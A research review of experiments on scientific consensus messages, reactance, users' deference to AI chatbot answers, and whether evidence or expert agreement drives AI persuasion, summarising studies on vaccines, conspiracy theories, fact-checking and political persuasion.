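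The difference between liberals and conservatives was not statistically significant, although 20 samples are too few to detect a small difference reliably. The confidence interval for conservatives runs from just below zero to 0.13, so the message may have had no effect on them, but it is very unlikely to have backfired much on average. The effect could still vary by setting, and Rode and colleagues estimate that in a new study of conservatives it could plausibly fall between −0.06 and 0.19. They conclude that conservatives may resist consensus messages, in the sense of being hard to persuade, without moving in the opposite direction.

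### Annoyance without backfire

In the second Polish vaccine experiment, Czarnek and Kossowska measured annoyance and attitudes in the same people. They asked participants how much the message had annoyed them, made them feel that others were imposing opinions on them, and made them think about why they disagreed. People who had read that 97% of medical scientists consider the vaccines safe and effective scored 0.42 points higher on these questions, a little under half a standard deviation.

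The control group had also read a consensus message, which stated that 97% of medical scientists believe regular oral hygiene is essential for healthy teeth and gums. Since both groups saw the same figure attributed to the same kind of expert, the format alone can't explain the extra annoyance. Hardly anyone disputes the value of brushing their teeth, whereas many Poles disputed the vaccines. The result fits the theory's prediction that people resent reported agreement mainly when it contradicts an opinion they want to keep, though some participants may simply have been tired of hearing about COVID-19.

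Reactance was highest among people on the political right, people who distrusted scientists and people who initially gave low estimates of the consensus. Yet among participants who had not answered the questions beforehand, the message raised perceived consensus by about 16 points for those with low trust in scientists and 7 points for those with high trust. Low-trust participants had more room to raise their estimates, but their annoyance evidently didn't stop them from doing so.

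Czarnek and Kossowska also found no link between reactance and changes in people's beliefs about the vaccine, their worry or their support for vaccination policies. They found a link only with the intention to get a booster, and only in the group that had read about teeth. Neither experiment showed any backfire. Most participants who found the message irritating seem to have kept roughly the same opinion, so a rise in reactance scores alone doesn't show that a consensus message has done harm.

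In their first experiment, Czarnek and Kossowska tried to prevent reactance. Before the 97% figure, one group read that there is a lot of information about vaccination and that public opinion is divided. This version raised perceived consensus by 9 points, about as much as the plain message, and was no better at changing attitudes. The experiment didn't measure reactance, so the softer wording may still have made the message less irritating.

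### Kahan's objection

Kahan gives another reason to expect resistance that doesn't depend on anger. In his account, called cultural cognition, people form beliefs about risks, and about what experts think, that fit the values of the groups they belong to. For the Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan and two colleagues asked a large sample of American adults whether they regarded particular scientists as experts on climate change, nuclear waste or the carrying of concealed handguns. People were more likely to say yes when the scientist's position suited their values.

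Someone who counts only scientists who share their view as experts can sincerely believe that most experts agree with them. When a message reports 97% agreement on the other side, this person can conclude, without feeling angry or pressured, that the survey asked the wrong scientists. Under Bayes' theorem, reported agreement also gives no reason to change belief to a listener who thinks the experts would agree whatever the evidence showed.

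The results of the 2015 gateway belief experiment fit only part of this account. In his reanalysis, Kahan found that the most common estimate of scientific agreement among people who read a message jumped from 50% to 97%, with nearly a third choosing exactly 97%. People who rejected the figure presumably would not have repeated it, though repeating a number from the previous page takes little conviction. Kahan detected no effect on these participants' own beliefs. Identity may affect whether people care about a report of agreement more than whether they accept it.

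Kahan accepts that the public regards scientific consensus as a valid guide to policy, but he has doubts about campaigns that rely on announcing it. Besides the backfire among supporters of free markets, he cites an experiment that found a backfire among politically sophisticated Republicans. Rode and colleagues' pooled results suggest that cases like these are exceptions, at least for climate change.

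### When a chatbot gives the advice

*Polite But Boring* tested how the wording of a chatbot's advice affects reactance. Its 158 American participants each had two short conversations with a chatbot, one about a personal choice such as diet or sleep and one about a social choice such as travel or voting. They imagined they were about to do something they had been advised against, told the chatbot so, and received a correction written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

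The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbot styles. The direct chatbot gave instructions, such as "You should not use a hosepipe." The polite one made suggestions with phrases like "you might consider". The hesitant one let a blunt opinion slip out before correcting itself, as in "Oh, watering with the hose, hmm I mean".

| Result | Direct | Polite | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|
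| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Responses describing an intention to change | 11% | 33% | 22% |

Compared with the polite style, the direct style raised anger by 0.70 standard deviations and perceived threat by 0.77, both fairly large effects. About half the responses to the direct chatbot showed no intention to change, compared with just over a quarter for the polite one. One participant wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct." Reactance theory describes this response, in which a person accepts advice as true and still wants to defy it. However, several people found the polite chatbot bland or said they would forget what it had told them.

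These results show that a chatbot's wording can provoke reactance, but not that the same words would have been less annoying from a human. The styles also differed in more than politeness, since some of the polite messages gave a reason for the advice, while the direct ones were short orders. Participants were acting out a scenario, so their intentions may not match what they would do in their own kitchens or at a real election. The chatbot was also correcting behaviour, which is more intrusive than answering a factual question.

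### Resistance to AI and resistance to persuasion

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, separated objections to AI from objections to persuasion. Their preregistered experiment had 1,800 participants each in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each person named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it. The descriptions differed in whether a human campaigner or an AI chatbot would talk to them, and whether the conversation was meant to inform or to persuade.

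The table gives the average effect of each change in points on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) | AI instead of human (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
| Wish to avoid future campaign contact | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
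| Willingness to take part | −0.18 / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.03 |

People felt much more threatened by an attempt to persuade them than by the use of AI. Persuasive intent raised perceived threat by about 0.5 standard deviations in both countries, while AI raised it by 0.11 in the US and 0.17 in the UK. But AI damaged the organisation's reputation at least as much as persuasion did, and reduced the acceptability of the outreach about as much. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think many people consider a machine the wrong kind of participant in a political conversation, even when it isn't pressuring them. In a further analysis, participants objected more strongly to AI than to persuasion when asked whether campaigns should operate this way.

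Contrary to the researchers' prediction, using AI did not amplify the negative reaction to persuasion. In the US, the effects of AI and persuasion added up, and in the UK their combined effect was smaller than their sum on four of the six outcomes. AI also made no detectable difference to people's willingness to take part. British participants who usually avoid talking about politics responded somewhat more favourably to the chatbot than others did, perhaps because arguing with a machine is less awkward.

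This experiment measured how people feel about the prospect of talking to a chatbot, since nobody in it talked to one or reported a change of belief. The campaign also approached participants, whereas someone who asks an AI assistant whether GM food is safe has invited an answer and should feel less threatened by it.

### Predictions for an AI that says "experts agree"

If reactance theory is right, an assistant that only reports expert agreement should annoy few users. "Nearly all food scientists consider GM food safe" contains no order and leaves the conclusion to the reader. "The science is settled, so you should stop worrying" adds a claim that the debate is over and an instruction about how to feel. The second answer should cause more reactance, mostly among users who are already worried about GM food and care about what they eat.

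Instructions are probably the most important thing to avoid, since most of the evidence on wording comes from messages that tell people what to do. Absolute words such as "undoubtedly" may add to the pressure, but studies rarely test them separately. An assistant can drop the instruction without weakening its factual claims. Changing "97% of scientists agree" to "some scientists think" might irritate fewer people, but it would misinform readers about how many scientists agree.

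It may also help to tell users that the decision is theirs. *Polite But Boring* cites an experiment by Carpenter and Pascual in which adding "but you are free" to a direct request made it less threatening than a plain request or a polite one, and more people complied. The Polish message about divided opinion is a reason for caution, although that message acknowledged disagreement without telling readers that the choice was theirs.

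Unrequested corrections probably provoke more resistance than answers to questions. One participant in the chatbot experiment complained of getting a "lesson on spending" without having asked for one. Someone looking for a recipe without GM ingredients would likely react similarly if an assistant brought up the scientific consensus.

If users who distrust food scientists resist because they feel pushed, as reactance theory suggests, a gentler answer should leave them less annoyed and somewhat more persuaded. If they resist because they don't regard those scientists as real experts, as Kahan's account suggests, a gentler answer may make the assistant more pleasant to use without changing what they think about GM food.

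## The case that users defer to AI answers and reason less

According to the third view, the main risk of AI consensus messages is that users will accept them without checking. Even an assistant that annoys nobody can do harm this way. Suppose a user asks whether GM food is safe and accepts a calm, accurate answer. The user now has a correct belief but has had no practice in weighing the evidence. Next week, the user may read a false claim about GM food that is stated just as confidently. Researchers who take this view mostly agree that AI answers change beliefs, and they ask how the answers affect people's own reasoning.

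### Offloading and surrender

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing mental work to a tool, such as a shopping list or a calculator. The person still decides what to calculate and notices if the result looks absurd. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) argue that AI assistants also encourage what they call cognitive surrender, which is adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no checking. A user who asks an assistant whether GM food is safe and repeats the answer is surrendering, whereas asking for the main studies and looking for gaps in the summary would be offloading.

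Shaw and Nave tested this in three experiments with 1,372 participants, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

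The table shows the percentage of puzzles participants answered correctly in two of the experiments. The first experiment had 359 participants in a university laboratory. The third had 450 online, some of whom earned money for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

| | First experiment | Third experiment, no reward | Third experiment, reward and feedback |
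|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% | 30.7% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, participants opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those with access to the chatbot were also more confident than those without it (77% against 65%), and their confidence didn't fall noticeably as the number of wrong answers rose.

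The 80% figure overstates how much people deferred to the chatbot. Participants without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed the faulty chatbot would probably have given the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If the chatbot made no difference on puzzles where people left it closed, the whole 14-point fall came from the 53% of puzzles where they opened it. The faulty chatbot would then have turned a right answer into a wrong one on roughly a quarter of those puzzles, which is still a large effect.

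Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from behaviour, so their data can't distinguish someone who works through the chatbot's explanation and finds it convincing from someone who copies the answer. Asking people which they did may not resolve this. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, multiple-choice survey questions failed to detect surrender, although students described it in focus groups and in their own written answers.

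Rewards and feedback helped people tell good advice from bad. In the third experiment, participants who got both rejected the chatbot's wrong advice about twice as often as those without rewards (42% against 20%), and followed its right advice slightly more often (92% against 88%). But when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than on a puzzle without AI. Everyone who got the reward also got the feedback, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

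Time pressure had a less clear effect. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy with and without AI, but people who opened the chatbot followed its wrong advice about as often as those with unlimited time (72% against 75%). When Shaw and Nave combined the experiments, they found that people under time pressure were less likely to both reject wrong advice and find the right answer.

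### Losing "I don't know"

The bat-and-ball puzzle takes only a little effort to solve, but with many factual questions a person either knows the answer or doesn't, and the sensible response may be to admit ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit ignorance when an AI offers an answer.

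Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could decline to answer any question. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers deliberately chose details that online text rarely mentions, and an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, that answered almost all the questions wrong. If the AI had been reliable, following it would have been sensible, and a fall in "I don't know" responses would have been hard to interpret.

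| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: participants also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% |
| 2: the same, with money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| 3: the same, with money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer appeared automatically | 35% | 1% |
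| 4: the same, with money at stake | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people with AI gave the right answer 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it, so some participants must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed. In the second experiment, AI also raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

Where money was at stake, participants won 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither won nor lost by declining, so they should have answered only when they thought they were probably right. In the third experiment, people without AI got 27% of questions right and 32% wrong and declined 41%, for an average loss of half a cent per question. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong and declined 8%, for an average loss of 6 cents. With stakes, participants asked the AI for help less often (4.5 times out of six, down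 from 5.3) and got more questions right. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI makes people less willing to withhold an answer, but not less able to.

They also argue that relying on this AI can't have been sensible delegation, because it was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. They saw a chatbot answering a question about a film, and in most people's experience chatbots usually get such questions right. Marcoccia and colleagues tried three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were often correct on all but the hardest of the six questions.

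The experiments therefore show that people have little protection against an AI that is wrong and sounds sure, but not that they are foolish to ask it. As Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If they do, the change would mostly be an improvement, because they would usually be giving correct answers instead.

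### Performance after the AI is gone

The stronger claim in the third view is that people who rely on AI later do worse without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials that tested this. In the first, 354 Americans worked through 15 fraction problems. About half had a GPT-5 assistant for the first 12. The assistant already had each solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. It was then removed without warning, and everyone worked on the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

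The second trial repeated the first with some corrections and had 667 participants. The third used reading comprehension questions and had 201. The table shows the results on the final three problems in each trial.

| Trial | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
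| 3: reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first trial is partly an artefact of how Liu and colleagues excluded participants. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Participants with AI could pass this test by copying, so 97% of them stayed in the analysis, compared with 74% of the control group, which lost its weakest members as a result. In the second trial, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (d = −0.20), and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

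How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. These groups had similar scores at the start, but participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn.

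It isn't clear whether these trials measured ability or motivation. Participants knew that their pay didn't depend on right answers and that wrong answers carried no penalty. Losing the assistant without warning might have made the last problems feel like a chore. Even if participants could have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each trial. But they may also have tried less hard on the problems they did attempt. Paying for correct answers on the final problems would help separate the two explanations.

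Missed practice could explain some of the remaining gap. By the final problems, the control group had just solved similar ones alone, while many people in the AI group had been copying answers. The AI group may therefore have failed to improve rather than lost a skill it already had. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so their results don't show whether the gap would have lasted until the next day.

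### Correct beliefs without lasting discernment

Fraction problems differ from questions about science or news. Rani and colleagues studied something closer to an AI consensus message, a chatbot that told people which news items were real. In each of three sessions over a month, participants first judged four pairs of headlines and images alone, then discussed them with the chatbot, which argued for the correct answer. Afterward, they judged new pairs without help. When participants started out wrong, they changed their minds in 81% of conversations.

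The 15-point fall in unaided accuracy by week 4 was in the judgements people made straight after talking to the chatbot. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before any AI help, was only 6.8 points lower in week 4 than at the beginning, a difference that chance could explain. Participants seem to have partly recovered between sessions, which suggests tiredness or temporary reliance more than a lasting loss of skill. The later items may also have been harder.

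The evidence that participants didn't learn much is better. The confidence interval for the change in their accuracy before AI help runs from a fall of about 15 points to a gain of about 2, so a month of corrections from an AI that was nearly always right seems to have improved their own judgement little or not at all. The fall after the conversations came almost entirely from people becoming more likely to accept fake items as real.

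Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants as initially sceptical of the chatbot but later convinced that it had taught them something. But another participant said the chatbot had checked sources "for me, so I was fairly passive in this process."

The way the chatbot taught may have contributed. Rani and colleagues compared the tactics it used in each conversation with users' accuracy on fake items. Guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (r = −0.18, which could be chance) and higher accuracy afterwards (r = 0.29). This fits the idea that questions take effort at first and help later. But the study examined more than 20 tactics, so a few such correlations would probably appear by chance, and it did not assign any tactic at random.

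### Early fact-checks from ChatGPT

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first warnings about AI and discernment. In the study, a representative sample of 2,159 Americans saw 40 real political news stories, half of them true and half false. Some participants also saw fact-checks written by ChatGPT 3.5, a model that is now obsolete.

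In a study by DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of 20 false headlines. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and gave uncertain answers on the other 13. Fact-checks written by humans raised participants' discernment by 18 points. Among participants who had to read ChatGPT's fact-checks, discernment fell by 4.5 points, which was within the range of chance. But belief in true headlines fell by 13 points when ChatGPT called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when its answers were uncertain. Readers may have taken phrases like "It is possible that" as mild support.

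*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reuses the same data and counts "unsure" as a wrong answer. By that measure, ChatGPT was right 52% of the time, about as often as a coin toss, so its advice couldn't have helped much.

Later studies with better tools are more favourable. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested a live chatbot that could search the web and found that it helped people tell true headlines from false ones. The paper gives three possible reasons why its results differ from those of 2024: ChatGPT 3.5 had no web search or special instructions for fact-checking, many of the earlier headlines were older, and the earlier participants saw screenshots instead of having a conversation. But the newer chatbot's wrong verdicts still swayed people. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* reported a similar result from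 an earlier experiment with 80 crowdworkers.

*CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese misinformation, provides some evidence that users don't defer to AI completely. On newer claims, the AI model alone was right 71% of the time. People who used it were right 74% to 83% of the time, depending on their education, and 77% to 87% when they could also search the web. Copying the model's answers would have given them a score of 71%, so they must have corrected some of its mistakes.

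### When deference is reasonable

Deferring to an assistant, like following expert opinion, can be good reasoning. Suppose a user is right about 60% of yes-or-no questions and an assistant is right about 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

- User right, assistant wrong: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
- User wrong, assistant right: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The user and the assistant therefore disagree on 42% of questions, and the user is right on only 6%, or one in seven disagreements. A user who can't tell which disagreement is the exception should follow the assistant every time, and will be right on 90% of questions instead of 60%. Insisting on independent judgement would make the user's beliefs less accurate, though an observer might call deferring surrender.

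Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy, and their first experiment supports this. If people had used the chatbot the same way regardless of its reliability, access to it would have raised their average accuracy as long as it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. GPT-4o fell far short of its usual performance only because hidden instructions made it give wrong answers. Experiments like this one and the film questions need frequent AI errors to measure deference, so they can't show how often deference does harm in everyday life.

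The argument depends on the assistant being more accurate than the user on the question being asked, and users have few ways to check this. An assistant may be right about the safety of GM food and wrong about the colour of a turtle, and use the same tone for both. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants who received rewards and feedback could see that the chatbot was often wrong. They got 63% of puzzles right with it and 64% without it, yet they still followed more than half of its wrong advice.

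Deference also works less well for someone whose job is to catch the assistant's mistakes, such as a journalist checking an AI summary. For that person, noticing when the AI is wrong matters more than being accurate with its help.

### Prompts that make users think

Designers can interrupt easy acceptance with cognitive forcing functions, which make users think before they continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on 214 people who were using AI for writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. The AI first showed a plan of its steps and then a draft based on that plan. Ghosh and colleagues planted an error in three of the five plans, and each error carried over into the draft.

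One group had to say what the AI must have assumed when it chose a particular step. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered neither.

People who thought about assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no questions. But in a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group's odds of correctly judging whether a draft contained an error were less than half those of the group with no questions. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question works best, but their data don't show that it is better than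 asking nothing. Participants also rated the "what if" question as more helpful, so users' preferences may be a poor guide to what works.

Ghosh and colleagues cite somewhat stronger evidence from Buçinca and colleagues, who found that requiring people to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance more than showing them the AI's explanation. People found the most effective interventions the most frustrating, which is a problem for any company that wants its users to come back.

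Changing how the AI helps may irritate users less than adding questions. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it, and a version designed as a tutor partly prevented this harm. Some of the students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* had worked out their own methods. They made the AI work in small steps they could test, edited its plans before it wrote any code, and asked it to explain what it had written.

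Another option is to collect the user's judgement before the AI gives its own. *Beyond AI advice* argues that combining separate human and AI judgements gives more accurate results than showing people the AI's advice. A second opinion is worth more when it is independent, and a user who agrees that GM food is safe after reading the assistant's answer adds nothing to it. If the user wrote down a view first, a disagreement would at least show them that there was something to check.

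## Whether the agreement or the evidence does the persuading

If users simply defer to an AI assistant, its verdict should be enough to change their minds. Someone who worries about GM food would worry less after reading "It's safe", and a list of safety studies would add little. Under the gateway belief model, users should also worry less once they learn that nearly all food scientists consider GM food safe, even if they don't hear why. But users may want reasons, in which case a bare report of agreement would persuade them much less than an answer that explains what researchers tested and found.

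Hearing that experts agree does little to persuade someone who distrusts them, but that person might still find a well-run feeding trial convincing. So if evidence persuades people independently of expert agreement, it should matter most for the doubters campaigners most want to reach.

### Removing the evidence from a conversation

The most direct test comes from research on conspiracy theories. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with an AI substantially reduced people's belief in these theories. To find out why, they ran two further experiments with 2,193 Americans, changing one feature of the conversation at a time (*Just the Facts*, 2026).

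Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. An AI model condensed this into a statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then had three rounds of conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 about the theory and rated the statement again. The first experiment had 1,290 participants, whose average starting rating was about 82.

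| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: the AI argued against the theory with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| Inform only | They told the AI to give information, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Short replies | They told the AI to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| Debate | They told participants to expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Disclosed aim | They told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
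| General statement | They left the participant's own evidence out of the rated statement | 13.3 |
| Early rating | They asked for the first rating before participants gave their evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | They told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the no-facts version differed reliably from the standard one, by an estimated 7.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 11.4). Among people who had leaned towards believing their theory, 16.5% leaned against it after the standard conversation, compared with 5.7% after the no-facts version.

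In the no-facts version, the AI still had instructions to make clear that it thought the theory was false, so this is close to a test of a verdict without reasons. Belief fell by 3.8 points, but some of that drop might have happened anyway. In the second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points in a control group that talked to the AI about an unrelated subject, and by 14.6 points among those who discussed their theory with the newer GPT-5.2. If scores in the first experiment would also have drifted down by 1.4 points, the verdict without reasons lowered belief by only about 2.4 points, compared with 9.5 for the verdict with reasons.

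The experiment isn't a pure test, though, because the AI replaced evidence with stories, analogies and emotional appeals. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked participants to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. A participant who had just laid out their evidence might find this less convincing than a plain "No, that's false." The experiment shows that evidence makes an AI's own opinion much more persuasive. It doesn't compare evidence with a report of what experts think, because the AI almost never mentioned expert agreement.

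### Changes that made no detectable difference

Reactance theory predicts that people will resist more if they know an AI is meant to change their minds, or if they expect a debate. Costello and colleagues found little sign of this. Belief fell 1.8 points less when the researchers disclosed the aim and slightly more when they announced a debate, but chance could explain both differences.

However, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. With roughly 130 people in most groups, it could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard conversation's effect. The interval for disclosure runs from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.5. Disclosure probably left at least half of the effect intact, but the data don't support a much stronger conclusion.

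The second experiment, with 903 participants, also tested whether a conversation was necessary. Some participants read a single message that answered the reasons they had given, and their belief fell by 11.8 points. Relative to the control group, this was about 79% of the full conversation's effect, although the true share could be anywhere from 58% to 101%. This makes the findings more relevant to ordinary questions about GM food or vaccines, where a user may read one answer and leave.

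The effect was modestly larger among people who trusted AI more. Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 participants, and found that each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale added about 2 points to the effect. But people with fairly low trust (one standard deviation below the average) still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than the control group, so deference to the AI may explain part of the effect but can't explain most of it.

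Participants' own explanations fit this account. Those who had become less certain mostly credited the AI's facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned its expertise or trustworthiness. Those whose certainty hadn't changed complained of thin evidence, but also of bias. People are not always good at explaining why they changed their minds, so these answers are weaker evidence than the comparison between groups.

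### Appeals to experts

Evidence and expert authority are hard to separate because they often appear in the same sentence. In one conversation about 9/11, the AI said that, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the steel reached up to 1,000°C. The reader learns a specific fact that bears on the theory, and also that an official body has investigated.

Costello and colleagues examined which persuasion tactics mattered by having GPT-4o rate the AI's opening messages for 16 of them. They grouped tactics that tended to occur together into five clusters. One cluster, "Sources & Experts", combines reports of expert consensus, citations of credible sources and suggestions for further reading. The next table shows how much further belief fell when a message scored one standard deviation higher on a cluster, holding the other clusters and the version of the conversation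 constant.

| Cluster | Extra fall in belief | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Facts & Evidence | 4.9 | 2.3 to 7.3 |
| Sources & Experts | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.2 |
| Rapport and common ground | −0.1 | −2.2 to 1.9 |
| Harms and empathy | −0.8 | −2.6 to 0.9 |
| Stories and metaphors | −1.1 | −2.9 to 0.8 |

Appeals to experts were the only other ingredient associated with larger falls in belief, and the difference between the top two rows could be due to chance. The association with expert appeals gives some support to the gateway belief model. If only facts persuaded people, citing experts should have added nothing once the analysis accounted for the facts.

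But the 3.2 points can't count as the effect of reporting a consensus, because the cluster mixes consensus with citations. Messages that scored high on it also tended to present evidence that conflicted with the theory. The tactics weren't assigned at random, so the AI may have cited experts more often when a theory was easy to refute, which would make the citations look more persuasive than they were. The full model implies that the no-facts AI should have lost about 16 points of persuasive effect by changing its tactics, but it lost 7. Either the figures in the table are too high, or the no-facts AI persuaded people in some other way that the clusters missed.

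No published experiment seems to have compared AI reports of expert consensus with and without evidence while also measuring reactance. In the closest study, which did not involve AI, Orchinik and colleagues found that a paragraph on the foundations of climate science added to the effect of reported agreement.

### Facts and social norms in political arguments

Political researchers have come closer to comparing the two kinds of appeal. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. AI models argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, following one of eight randomly assigned instructions. The "information" instruction was to give plenty of facts and evidence, while the "norms" instruction was to show that other people agree, especially people who are similar or important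 to the listener. Others included telling stories, appealing to moral values, and listening carefully before arguing. A basic instruction was just to be as persuasive as possible.

The information instruction worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, 2.3 points more than the basic instruction. The next-best instruction beat the basic one by 1.4 points, so the norms instruction trailed the information instruction by at least 0.9 points.

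This counts somewhat against the idea that agreement itself persuades people, but the agreement was among the listener's friends and role models, not experts. Most of these issues also involved policy preferences that no group of experts could settle. And the AI could use facts under any of the instructions, so the experiment compared what the AI was told to emphasize rather than messages with and without facts.

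Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all the conditions they tested.

This is compatible with the short-replies version of the conspiracy experiment, where the AI made about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26 and persuaded people at least as well. At 0.3 points per claim, making eight or nine fewer claims would reduce the effect by only about 2.6 points, far less than that experiment could reliably detect.

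The two projects also had fairly similar results for single messages. In the political experiments, a 200-word message was roughly 66% to 71% as persuasive as a conversation with the same model, compared with 79% for conspiracy theories.

Asking for more facts made the AI less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o received the information instruction, fact-checks rated 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The errors were probably a by-product of saying more. They don't seem to be what made it persuasive, since a model told to make up information was no more persuasive than one that wasn't.

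### AI against expert persuaders

If AI's influence comes from the amount of information it provides, it should persuade better than even skilled humans, who can't type as fast. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in text conversations about British policy issues. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinions, relative to a chat on a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved them.

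| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. For the second round, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The coached debaters did better than the people in the first four rows of human competitors, but still fell well short of the AI.

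The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. If that lead had come from people's respect for machines, it should have survived the limit. But people also found the limited AI more human, so the limit may have changed how they saw the AI as well as how much they learned from it.

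A confident tone doesn't explain the AI's lead either. It used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders did, though it also hedged less.

Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were very poor at spotting errors. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

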